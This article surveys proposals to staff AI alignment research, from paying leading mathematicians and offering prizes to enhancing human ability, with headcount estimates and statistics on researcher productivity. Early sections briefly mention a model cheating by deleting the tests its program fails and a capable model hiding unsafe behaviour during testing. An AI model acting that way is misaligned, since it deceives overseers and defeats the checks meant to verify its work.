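# Recruiting top scientists or creating more capable people for AI alignment research

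## The two strategies and the reasoning behind them

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is small, and some people who work in it or fund it think its greatest shortage is of exceptional minds. They have proposed two strategies. The recruitment strategy is to pay or persuade leading mathematicians, scientists, engineers and other exceptional people to work on alignment. The creation strategy is to fund methods, mostly biological, that would produce more capable people, some of whom might then work on alignment.

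### Alignment and capabilities

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whether or not it makes them safer. Training a model to write longer programs is one example. Alignment research includes studying whether that model cheats, for example by deleting the tests its program fails, and how to train it not to.

Mainstream AI research and alignment research call for different evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that mainstream researchers show what a system can do and mostly report its average performance. Alignment researchers have to show what a system will not do, even when somebody is trying to make it misbehave, and they have to care about the worst case. A success rate of 99.9% would be excellent on most tests of AI, but in alignment a single failure among the other 0.1% might be a catastrophe. Researchers also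 cannot run the decisive experiment, because it would mean letting the catastrophe happen, and a capable model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Navaie doubts that alignment could have a similar numerical target, because it has no comparable accident record and no settled list of ways to fail.

"AI safety" includes company procedures, regulation and misuse as well as alignment, and most headcounts cover safety as a whole. Within alignment, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) distinguishes "forward" methods, which change how developers train and design a system, from "backward" methods, such as monitoring and adversarial testing, which limit the harm from a system whose training has not fully worked.

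Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), many safety properties correlate so closely with general ability that a developer can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. It is also hard to predict which safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) have this fault. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to redirect brilliant people into safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI with general human-level ability, distinguishes the range of systems that people can handle safely, which safety research widens, from the frontier of what AI can do, which AI research as a whole advances. A recruit who advanced both equally would not obviously have helped.

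### How many people do it

A September 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The best-fitting curve for the technical numbers since 2010 grows by 21% a year, or roughly 125 more people annually from a base of 600.

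The author found organisations with an AI search tool, visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. The estimates include 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. One commenter objected that this counted only people at AI safety organisations and left out academics who do the same work under another name. The author agreed. There is also some overcounting. The list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of the centre guessed that perhaps a quarter of them worked on governing the most advanced AI.

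A second count, from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, covers only large companies. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. The rest are not all capabilities researchers, since companies of that size also employ lawyers and salespeople. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at around 200, while the forum post lists 15 technical people and 10 in governance. OpenAI may have hired some in the intervening months, but most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "safety". A cautious estimate is that the field has between several hundred and a few thousand people.

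Most of the technical staff listed in the forum post do experimental work. The post classes some groups as theoretical or as "agent foundations" (roughly, the mathematics of idealised decision-makers), and those still active in 2025 had about a dozen people in total. Hiring ten mathematicians for this work would nearly double the number of people doing it, though it would be a small addition to a field of 600.

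### The shared premise

Both strategies assume that a few exceptional people could do what many ordinary researchers cannot. People mean two rather different things by this.

The modest claim is that an exceptional researcher is worth many ordinary ones, because research output is heavy-tailed, with a small share of people producing a large share of the results. If that is the only advantage, enough ordinary researchers could do the same work. Suppose each recruit does the work of ten others. Ten recruits would help, but not decisively, because they would add the equivalent of 100 researchers, which is less than the technical field already gains in a year.

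The ambitious claim is that no number of ordinary researchers could solve some problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known advocates of the creation strategy, believe this. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online companion, they argue that alignment is solvable in principle, but that people are nowhere close to solving it and are not yet able enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that they have one. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell whether they knew how to make gold or only felt that they did. Their contrasting example is Einstein, who reached general relativity by thinking hard about rather little evidence. They suggest that people one or two steps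 beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they don't.

This fits the evidence that alignment researchers have to work with. A large group of competent people will eventually succeed if experiments quickly expose bad ideas, but a researcher's ability to recognise a bad idea without an experiment matters much more when nobody can run the decisive one. But Einstein is a single case chosen in hindsight, and his success does not show that a funder could have identified him beforehand or that his gift would have worked on a different kind of problem.

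Employers in the field tend to hold a milder view. Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities. She told Business Insider that the main bottleneck in AI safety research is people, not money, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR then had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, but still could not grow as fast as it wanted. This is decent evidence of a shortage of qualified people, but much weaker evidence of a shortage of geniuses, since a manager who cannot find enough competent staff would say the same thing.

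In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang attribute advances in AI capabilities to the world's elite researchers and treat competition between American and Chinese models as a proxy for competition over talent. If they are right, alignment funders are competing for people whom richer employers also want.

### Who doubts it

Some critics think that even the most capable researchers could not solve alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) states that position in its title and raises the question of what else the effort spent on alignment might have achieved. It cites work on impossibility results, which are proofs that no method can provide a certain kind of guarantee. Even von Neumann could not get around such a proof, but it rules out only the guarantee it describes, and a weaker one might still be worth having.

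Others expect AI to do most of the alignment research. frmsaul (2026) writes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that the AI companies' main alignment strategy is to use AI to speed up safety research. The natural tasks to give it are those with a numerical result anyone can check, such as making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. People would still decide which numbers are worth improving and whether a technique will keep working on smarter models. On their companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares object to the general idea of using AI for alignment research, arguing that an AI able to solve the deep problem would already be dangerous and that nobody could check its answer. This objection is weak for tasks whose results anyone can check. The two sides disagree about how much of alignment is left once AI has done those tasks, and whether the rest takes rare judgement or only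 ordinary good sense.

Navaie's study of how the field works raises a less dramatic doubt. In a sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and one person coded it, and Navaie treats it as a pilot. But if unchecked claims are a large part of the field's problem, patient people who check others' results would help, and they would not need to be exceptional.

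Whether exceptional people would make the difference depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Hubinger borrows a graph from the researcher Chris Olah that shows different views of the problem's difficulty as different probability distributions. Exceptional people make the difference only if the difficulty falls in the middle of such a graph, because the existing field will manage without them if alignment is easy, and they will fail too if it is impossible.

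### Three groups called "talent"

A funder who says the field is short of talent may mean eminent researchers, able people nobody has recognised yet, or people who do not yet exist.

Eminent researchers are easy to find because outsiders can verify a proved theorem or a major prize without understanding the work. But these researchers usually have a subject, a post and students already, and little reason to leave them. A gifted student at an obscure university is harder to identify but may well be delighted to be asked. The recruitment strategy covers both groups, since both are already exceptional, although most of its advocates talk about the eminent. A funder cannot find or recruit people who do not yet exist, and can only try to make it more likely that they will be born.

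A very large salary might attract an eminent researcher, but it does not help identify unrecognised ones. A test, a competition or a training place would do more to find them. METR's half-million-dollar jobs appeal to people who can already do the work and know that they can.

### Some statistical terms

A standard deviation measures how far members of a group typically lie from the group's average. Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. A score of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above average, and about one person in 44 scores higher. About one in 740 scores higher than 145, which is three standard deviations above average. These figures measure how rare a score is, not how much more a person with that score will discover, and people who argue about either strategy often confuse the two.

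A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities move together, with 0 meaning no consistent tendency and 1 meaning a perfect match. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.5 with later research performance. Applicants who score two standard deviations above average on the test will then perform, on average, one standard deviation above average as researchers. Some will do far better than that and others worse, so the top scorers and the top researchers will only partly overlap.

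A person's counterfactual contribution is what they add beyond what would have happened without them. If a mathematician proves a theorem in March that a rival would have proved in September, the contribution is having the proof six months earlier, however famous the theorem becomes. Similarly, if the next candidate for a job was nearly as good as the person hired, the contribution is the small difference between the two, minus the value of what the person hired would otherwise have done.

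### What has to go right

For recruitment to work, a funder must identify someone whose ability would be valuable in alignment, and that person must accept the offer. The recruit must then become good at a new subject after years spent on another. Finally, the resulting work must bear on alignment and be something that would not have appeared anyway. The chances of these four steps multiply, so if each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded (a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic), one approach in sixteen succeeds.

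But a funder can approach many people and loses little when one refuses. A hundred approaches at those odds would yield about six useful researchers. This is reassuring only if the failures are independent. If eminence in mathematics doesn't carry over to alignment, all hundred will fail for the same reason.

The creation strategy requires more steps than recruitment. Scientists must develop a method that works and is safe enough to use. Parents must choose it and have children. The children must grow up and get an education, which takes about two decades, and as adults they can choose any career, including capabilities research. Those who choose alignment must still learn the field and do useful work in it, as recruits must. A method that worked on adults would eliminate the wait for children to be born and grow up, but those adults could still choose other careers.

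The largest risk of enhancement comes at the start, because if the method fails there will be no enhanced researchers, however much the funder spends on the later steps. If it works, it could produce more highly capable people than any recruiter could find in the existing population, and perhaps more capable ones. On their companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares envision many such researchers rather than a lone genius. They expect modestly enhanced people to have much the same emotions and motives as everyone else, which is their main reason for trusting such people over AI with the alignment problem, but they concede that it is reasonable to worry that such a group might try to seize power.

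The creation strategy also needs more time than AI developers may allow. *Against racing to AGI* argues that when developers race, AI spends less time at each level of capability, so safety researchers get less done before the next level arrives. The companion site acknowledges that its own proposal, making people smarter than Einstein, would not help if a breakthrough came in 2028 or 2032. It says the enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on the problem, so frontier AI development would have to stop first, and that even then it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. Recruitment does not require a halt, because a mathematician who accepts an offer this year can start this year.

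## Proposals to offer leading mathematicians and scientists millions of dollars

*Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Greg Colbourn, 2023) describes the recruitment strategy in the most detail. Colbourn wanted a funder to offer $5 million for a year's work on alignment to someone like Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics), or Gennady Korotkevich, a champion competitive programmer. Contracts could be as short as three months, and the sum could be as high as $1 billion.

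### Colbourn's fellowship

Colbourn thought academics would take such an offer seriously if it came as a prestigious, invitation-only fellowship backed by universities such as Oxford or Berkeley. One simple rule would be to invite every Fields medallist. His broader rule was to ask leading alignment researchers whom they would want on a "dream team" and invite anyone they named who was otherwise unlikely to work on the problem.

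Invitees would start with a two-week retreat, all expenses paid, and could bring their families. They would spend the first week on assigned reading and the second in seminars and dinners with alignment researchers. Those who showed real interest would get a longer sabbatical, during which they would work mostly from home and keep their university posts. Their universities would also get money. Colbourn imagined $5 million for the University of California, Los Angeles, on top of $10 million for Tao. Fellows would not have to publish or produce results, though they would discuss their work in confidence with a panel.

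The retreat makes the plan less extravagant than its title suggests. For the cost of two weeks in a nice place, a funder could have learned whether eminent people would come and whether the problem held their interest.

No funder tried the proposal. Colbourn worked on the document from November 2021 to November 2022 and was about to publish it when FTX collapsed. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had been giving large sums to AI safety, and its collapse made a proposal to spend millions per person look tasteless. Colbourn had also approached people and organisations privately. When a commenter later asked about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, he replied that people there knew of the idea but none was keen enough to attempt even the retreat. He guessed that they feared the downside, and that the idea had sounded stranger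 before ChatGPT. He had also been cautious, because he thought an offer from a lone "crypto millionaire" might make the whole field look like cranks, and he wanted a respected institution to go first.

By the time Colbourn published, in March 2023, GPT-4 had come out and he thought it was too late for the fellowship to be the best option. He preferred a global moratorium on building AGI (AI with general human-level ability), though he still hoped somebody would run the fellowship. Mathematicians who have since taken up the subject rank the options similarly. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a fellow medallist who has moved into AI safety, expects a treaty slowing AI development to do far more than better mathematical foundations, especially in the short term. Gowers still thinks the mathematics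 is worth doing, since if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, it would save over eight million lives in expectation.

### The premises

Colbourn's argument has the same form as Gowers's sum, a small chance multiplied by enormous stakes, but it needs several further premises.

One argument for these proposals is that a very small number of people could solve alignment. Colbourn contrasts it with climate change, where a brilliant new energy source would still need vast numbers of people to install it. An alignment proof would only have to convince a small group, who would then build it into a single system, the first AGI. This is the weakest part of the case because it assumes that the solution looks like a proof and that one developer builds AGI first. If the solution is instead a collection of techniques that every company must adapt to every new model, one person's insight is worth much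 less.

Colbourn also has to assume that a funder can find the right people. He accepts that luck contributes to great achievements and that the best people in one field are rarely the best in another, as with Michael Jordan, who could not become a top baseball player. He argues that past achievement remains the best available guide. He may be right, but relying on it can still be a poor way to spend $5 million, which would pay about ten of the half-million-dollar salaries METR was offering in 2026.

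He expects recruits to learn the field quickly. It has few settled methods, so a week with an introductory course might be enough, and newcomers could bring fresh ideas. But the lack of settled methods also makes it harder to show newcomers when their ideas are bad.

Colbourn doubts that people who say money doesn't motivate them have thought about what they could do with it besides spend it on themselves. A mathematician who wants more good mathematics in the world could endow scholarships or found an institute. Colbourn was encouraged when Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, agreed to join OpenAI to work on alignment.

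Finally, Colbourn assumed that donors had more money than good uses for it, which became less plausible after FTX failed. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a programme that was actually funded, also sought to attract people new to alignment, with grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Its $10 million budget would have paid for two of Colbourn's fellows for a year.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dismissed the idea in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In his view, paying $5 million each to "legible geniuses", people whose brilliance outsiders can easily verify, can't be expected to produce great alignment work.

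He argues that these people's talent is easy to recognize partly because they work in fields where everyone soon finds out whether a result is right, and that they might not do as well without that feedback. They also chose a field that would display their talent, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. He thinks they probably lack whatever alignment requires, because hardly anyone has it.

Colbourn replies that all this may be true, but somebody should find out by trying. This answers the point about rarity better than the point about feedback. If the necessary talent is rare, the odds are lower for every recruit, including the ordinary ones the field hires now, and Yudkowsky concedes that very able people have better odds than a random stranger, especially if they are in their twenties, interested and have done the reading. That describes a graduate student better than a Fields medallist,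 and Colbourn does suggest approaching the students of prizewinners. Mathematicians are also used to working for years without feedback on whether an approach will succeed, but a successful one ends in a proof that other people can check, and an alignment researcher may never have anything so conclusive.

Yudkowsky also objected that the recruits would not know where the real difficulties lie and could not tell good work from bad. He thought the funders could not either, unless he evaluated everything for them, and he said he lacked the stamina for that. Colbourn's dream team partly addresses this objection because experts would choose the recruits, but he says less about who would evaluate their work. He thinks it silly to supervise people cleverer than oneself and would have alignment researchers act as a sounding board. But if the panel cannot supervise the fellows, it probably cannot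 tell whether they wasted the year.

Yudkowsky himself would have slightly more hope in a credible promise to pay large sums to people after they had produced good work. Funders would no longer have to predict who will succeed, but the plan has a similar problem, because someone would still have to recognise success. Elsewhere in the same list, he writes that the field cannot recognise real progress and that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

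He thinks physicists and mathematicians can be useful. In the worlds he expects to survive, half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. Those people were choosing a field at the start of their careers, when they are much easier to redirect. Occasionally an established physicist or mathematician takes up alignment with ordinary research funding. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) funds a project by the string theorist Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both of Stanford, on making AI training more predictable.

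### Is mathematical ability the right ability?

On LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of alignment, people disagreed about whether Tao was the right kind of person to recruit. One sceptic argued that mathematicians explore a domain they already know, whereas alignment researchers must use existing knowledge to predict what will happen in a new one. The sceptic thought political forecasting in a time of upheaval would be a closer test, and would have been more excited about Tao if he had done it as a hobby.

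A defender replied that the most famous mathematicians are famous for opening up new domains, whereas forecasting mostly means aggregating data and expert opinion, where too much creativity may even hurt. The defender thought the best researchers might be more than a thousand times as good as the average one, and found it laughable that alignment researchers might give Tao a trial and turn him down. The sceptic did not find this laughable, arguing that English professors could tell whether Tao had a gift for writing even though he is far better than they are at mathematics.

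The sceptic eventually conceded that mathematical genius might correlate quite highly with talent for alignment, but doubted that people could use that talent after a whole career in pure mathematics. By then the two were mainly arguing about how changing fields late affects people.

A MIRI employee reportedly said that AI safety had no good, precisely stated mathematical questions for a leading mathematician to work on, and that money might get their attention but probably would not change what they worked on. Some mathematicians are more hopeful. Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, calls mathematics critical to understanding a technology's foundations, and Gowers thinks mathematicians' training suits them to the work, though both are assessing their own profession.

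Supporters of the idea also disagreed about which mathematician to hire. One preferred Peter Scholze to Tao, arguing that Scholze was probably the greatest active mathematician, had built his career on areas of mathematics that, like alignment, lacked a settled framework, and was interested in getting computers to check proofs. But this supporter was quite confident that Scholze would be too busy to come. Tao's supporters emphasised his range, from image processing to a blog post on how a boat can sail faster than the wind. Scholze's record is the closer match if alignment needs new concepts, and Tao's if it needs somebody to model messy systems, but nobody knows which it needs more.

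Another participant had come to think that searching for geniuses was a mistake, and wanted instead to hire PhD students in large numbers. Of these students, 80% would be promised research posts for three to five years, and 80% of that group would be promised tenure afterwards, so about 64% of the students would get permanent jobs. The participant argued that gifted mathematicians care much less about getting rich than about having a secure post before they are 35.

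### Paying a thousand researchers to fail

*Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a LessWrong post that expands on somebody else's comment, proposes paying the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each ($1 billion in total) to spend three months on alignment, and offering another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers could not refute. Nobody would expect a solution, but the hope is that researchers who had tried and failed would be far more willing to say that alignment is a real, unsolved problem. A commenter elsewhere on the site described a smaller scheme that would pay a hundred leading machine-learning researchers and mathematicians $1 million each over a year and offer a standing $100 million prize.

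The thousand-researcher plan avoids Yudkowsky's objections because it does not depend on the recruits doing good work. But it can persuade them only if they agree that they have failed, and one commenter expected a thousand researchers to return with a thousand reasons for thinking they had succeeded. Another commenter on *Convincing All Capability Researchers* gave a real example. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed an AI that is uncertain what people want, and so treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it should allow this. Yudkowsky apparently thinks he has refuted this proposal, but Russell, who had discussed it with the commenter, disagrees. If two people who have thought about the problem for years cannot agree that an idea has failed, a newcomer with $100 million at stake is unlikely to admit that their own has.

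In a parody of the proposal, a commenter offers a hundred alignment researchers the same money to produce an argument for AI risk that capabilities researchers can't refute, and predicts that when they fail they will be more likely to say the problem isn't real. One reader said he probably couldn't produce such an argument but would still believe in the problem. He expected capabilities researchers to be just as stubborn.

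Another practical worry was that employers would resent losing their staff for three months, so someone suggested staggering the leave over two years. Someone else thought that handling fifty influential researchers well might be more valuable than handling a thousand badly. One commenter feared that people who suddenly had a million dollars would retire or take a long break, although anyone who wants capabilities research to slow down might see that as a benefit.

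### Prizes

A funder who offers a prize doesn't have to guess who will succeed. In late 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, spent about 16 hours studying the idea of a very large alignment prize and estimated that it would likely cost between $10 million and $2 billion. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had already expressed tentative interest in spending around $1 billion this way.

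The study estimated how many hours of work a prize would buy by looking at the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. The researcher took an estimate that people had spent a million hours on one of the problems and multiplied it by seven to get 7 million hours over about 20 years. A reasonably successful alignment prize might attract one-fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours. People had by then spent roughly 3.1 million hours on AI safety in total. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 per hour of work, and a $100 million prize that attracted as many people would cost about $570 per hour.

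These figures could be far too low. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, was more than 140 years old when the prize was announced, and mathematicians would have worked on it without the prize. The figures could also be too high, because they count the whole prize as spent, but a funder keeps the money if nobody wins. Rethink Priorities thought an unclaimed prize would probably harm the field's reputation. It later judged the Millennium problems a poor comparison because they carry so much prestige.

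The larger obstacle is finding a question that matters, that an outsider can work on, and whose answer everyone would recognize. The study's examples include working out exactly what every part of an image-recognition network does. Questions like that are closer to engineering than to theory, so a well-designed prize might attract very different people from the ones Colbourn wanted. A contestant with a good job may also give the problem only a few spare hours, whereas a salaried fellow has agreed to work on it full time.

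### Hassabis's "Avengers"

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a team much like Colbourn's, but would assemble it later. In *DeepMind* (2022), a set of excerpts from the company's podcast, he suggests that developers approaching AGI might stop improving their systems and analyse them in minute detail, perhaps even proving things about them mathematically. He would want the world's greatest minds working on the problem at that point. He had spoken to Tao about it, and considered the problem more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis. He called the idea "Avengers assembled", after the film superheroes.

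Listeners asked why he would wait, since he thought AGI might be only a decade away and, if there was enough work for all the best scientists, they could begin at once. The advantage of waiting is that the mathematicians would have a real system to study instead of an imagined one. But it depends on somebody recognising the moment soon enough, on competitors pausing too, and on the recruits learning a new field in the time left. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a listener's notes on a later interview, reports that he still recommended the idea for the last few years before AGI, now as a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory.

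### How a big offer could do harm

Colbourn saw a significant risk that his own plan would speed up capabilities research. Some recruits might take the money without caring about the problem. Others might begin sincerely, get used to being rich and move to an AI company, or conclude that the danger was exaggerated and that building AGI was a good idea. He would ask for a rough research plan before the fellowship began and turn away anyone whose plan missed the point. That could screen out recruits who only wanted the money, but it wouldn't stop others from changing their minds later.

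He also worried about impressive work that is irrelevant to the danger. Researchers would feel obliged to read a Fields medallist's paper on alignment even if it missed the problem entirely, and some would copy it. Colbourn was willing to accept a lot of "fake" research to get more of the best kind. That is worthwhile only if people can tell the two apart, and another of his precautions makes this harder. Fellows would be under no pressure to publish, so that dangerous ideas would not spread, but fewer outsiders would then see the work and find its mistakes.

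### The email to Tao

In June 2022 a LessWrong user called P. decided that someone should ask Tao directly, and posted a draft email for readers to object to by 23 June. The thread quotes Yudkowsky as saying that MIRI would "absolutely pay him if he showed up", but that every adviser he consulted had told him you can't pay people of Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that MIRI had already found this to be true of university professors.

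In the draft, P. told Tao that two leaders of AI organisations wanted him, that the problem was "very very important and urgent" and that it would affect his family. The most popular reply called this pushy. Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's idea of what was urgent, and the names P. mentioned might mean little to him. The links went to introductory courses, but a mathematician would want the technical arguments specialists make to one another. A reader with a mathematics background pointed out that cranks already fill the comments on Tao's blog with advice on how to spend his time, and that he sensibly ignores them.

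Others worried that each clumsy approach would make Tao less patient with the next, and that if the forum encouraged such approaches, he might soon be getting phone calls and visits to his office. Many thought the request should come from someone he knew, or from an academic who took the risk seriously, and should contain a real mathematical problem. Several preferred to look for people who were equally gifted but less famous. One suggested Maxim Kontsevich, who had said on a 2014 panel that AI might match human mathematicians within our lifetimes and that working on it might be immoral.

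P. held off on contacting Tao after hearing that someone with a much better chance was about to do so, and turned to Hassabis and Kontsevich instead. When a reader later asked for news, nobody reported a result. The thread offers little evidence about whether Colbourn's plan would have worked, since the draft mentioned pay only in passing and never gave an amount.

Tao did later take a public position on the danger. In September 2026 he published a guest post on his blog by the Oxford mathematician Ben Green (2026). *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* announced that 42 mathematicians had written to the Royal Society's president about the speed of AI development. Tao added a note saying that he supported the letter but was not eligible to sign it because he had worked with the AI industry.

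## How much researchers differ in output and impact

One of Colbourn's fellows would cost as much as ten well-paid researchers, so a funder needs to know whether one person can do more than those ten. Nobody has a good measure of what a scientist's work is worth, but a century of data shows large differences in how many papers scientists publish and how many citations those papers get.

### Lotka's count and Shockley's eight steps

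In 1926 Alfred Lotka found a pattern in the number of papers that individual chemists had published. As *Lotka's law* (Black 2004) defines it, the number of authors with n papers is about 1/nᵃ of the number with one paper, where a is often close to 2. If a is exactly 2, about 61% of authors have only one paper, and for every 100 of them there are 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

This is a power law, which means that the number of authors falls as a fixed power of the number of papers they write. Very prolific authors are common enough under this law that the top 1%'s share of papers depends on the most papers any one author can write. If nobody could write more than 100, the most prolific 1% of authors would write about 19% of all papers. With a limit of 1,000, they would write 38%. With no limit, one author in a million would have more than 600,000 papers, so the law must stop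 holding at some level of output.

In 1957, William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, proposed an explanation for such differences. He had collected counts of papers and patents from Bell Laboratories and other research institutions, and found that most researchers produced little and a few a great deal. An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, describes his reasoning. To publish a paper, a researcher must think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist in revising it. Shockley supposed that a researcher's publication rate is proportional to the product of their abilities at these eight steps.

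Small advantages then multiply, so someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight steps produces 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. If the abilities were averaged instead, the same person would produce only 50% more. Weaknesses multiply too, so a researcher who is average at seven steps and a tenth as good as average at the eighth produces a tenth of the average output. Two of the eight steps are submitting papers and revising them, which depend more on persistence than on brilliance.

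One reader of the post calculated that only about one researcher in 256 would be above average at all eight steps, if the abilities were independent. Another pointed out that collaborators can make up for each other's weaknesses. So recruiting a team of ordinary people with different strengths might achieve what only a rare individual could do in Shockley's model.

Shockley also argued that managers should hire the best researchers and pay them more, because the best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50% to 100% more than the average one but produce ten times as much. The benefit shrinks as the premium grows, and a funder who pays ten times the average salary for ten times the output gets no more research per dollar.

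### What the spread implies

Multiplying many independent factors produces a lognormal distribution, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. How unequal people's output is then depends only on the standard deviation of its logarithm. If that is 1 (using natural logarithms), someone one standard deviation above the median produces 2.7 times as much as the median person, and someone two above produces 7.4 times as much.

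The top 1% produce a share of the total equal to Φ(s − 2.33), where s is that standard deviation and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. This share is about 9% if s is 1 and about 20% if s is 1.5. Somebody with 26 times the median output is one in about 1,700 people if s is 1, and one in 65 if s is 1.5.

*How much does performance differ between people?*, a research review by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, reports that the top 1% of people in jobs such as cooking produce 3.7% of the output. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the value. Scientists with long careers are much closer to the cooks. The most prolific 1% of them write 4% of the papers, and the most cited 1% get about 7% of the citations.

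These figures are lower than Lotka's rule would suggest, partly because they leave out the many people who publish once or twice and then stop. Daniel and Todd also found that more select groups tend to be more unequal. Among scientists with a substantial record in the journal *Nature*, the top 1% get 26% of the citations, even when credit for each paper is split among its coauthors. Daniel and Todd warn that lognormal distributions and power laws are hard to tell apart in real data, so a curve fitted to ordinary professors is not a reliable way to estimate what a one-in-a-million scientist could do.

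### Ability and luck in physicists' careers

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to separate ability from luck. They started with 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, and kept the 2,887 with publishing careers of at least 20 years, at least ten papers and at least one paper every five years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations ten years after publication.

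A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any other in the sequence. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while the chemist John Fenn did his prizewinning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper in their first 20 years, but shuffling the order of each person's papers didn't change this pattern. Physicists had more highly cited papers in the years when they published more, and there was no sign that they were getting better or worse.

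If timing is random, perhaps success is too. Sinatra and colleagues tested this by supposing that all physicists draw their papers' impact from the same pool and differ only in how many they write. That model couldn't reproduce the way a physicist's best paper depends on how many others they wrote and how well those did. The model that worked was

impact of a paper = Q × p

where p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from a pool common to everyone, and Q is a number that belongs to the scientist. They estimated Q from the average logarithm of a scientist's citations, so one enormous hit hardly changes it. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. Q was also stable. Among 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the values for the first and second halves of a career differed by no more than chance would explain in 95% of cases.

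The model also did well in six other disciplines, and *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that it beat a purely random model for other creative work. But *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) showed that a constant Q cannot explain how impact changes within a career, because people have periods of unusually good work. These streaks start at random, but a scientist's two best papers are more likely to fall close together than chance would predict. A funder who recruits someone straight after a major success may be hiring them as a streak ends.

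Luck accounts for about 82% of the variation in the logarithm of a single paper's citations, according to published estimates, far more than Q does. Daniel and Todd calculate that a physicist at the threshold of the top 1% has a Q only 2.9 times the median. But Q raises the impact of every paper, and some people write many more papers than others, so a physicist at the top-1% threshold for total citations has 7.5 times the median. A physicist at the one-in-10,000 threshold has about 25 times the median.

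A high Q raises the chance of a breakthrough more than it raises average citations. About one physicist in 740 has a Q of 10, and such a physicist gets about four times as many citations per paper as the median physicist. If the fitted curves hold, about 2% of that physicist's papers will be among the top 0.1% of all papers for impact, compared with 0.03% of the median physicist's, a ratio of about 70 to one. This ratio is the best argument in these data for paying ten salaries for one person. But it is fragile because it depends on the far tail of a lognormal curve, and Sinatra and colleagues did not test whether another heavy-tailed curve would fit better.

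Even then, 70 median physicists writing at the same rate would together produce as many of these papers. The model doesn't include discoveries that only a high-Q scientist can make. So it supports the modest claim that some researchers are worth many others, but it can't test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that no number of ordinary people could solve some problems.

### Could equally able people have such unequal careers?

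If every physicist had the same Q and wrote one paper, luck alone would give the top 1% about 9% of the citations, which is more than the real top 1% get over their careers. Luck averages out over more papers, so the top 1% would get between 3% and 4% if everyone wrote five, and about 2% if everyone wrote 28, the median number in Sinatra's data. Luck that is independent from paper to paper can therefore explain one famous paper, but not most of the difference between long careers.

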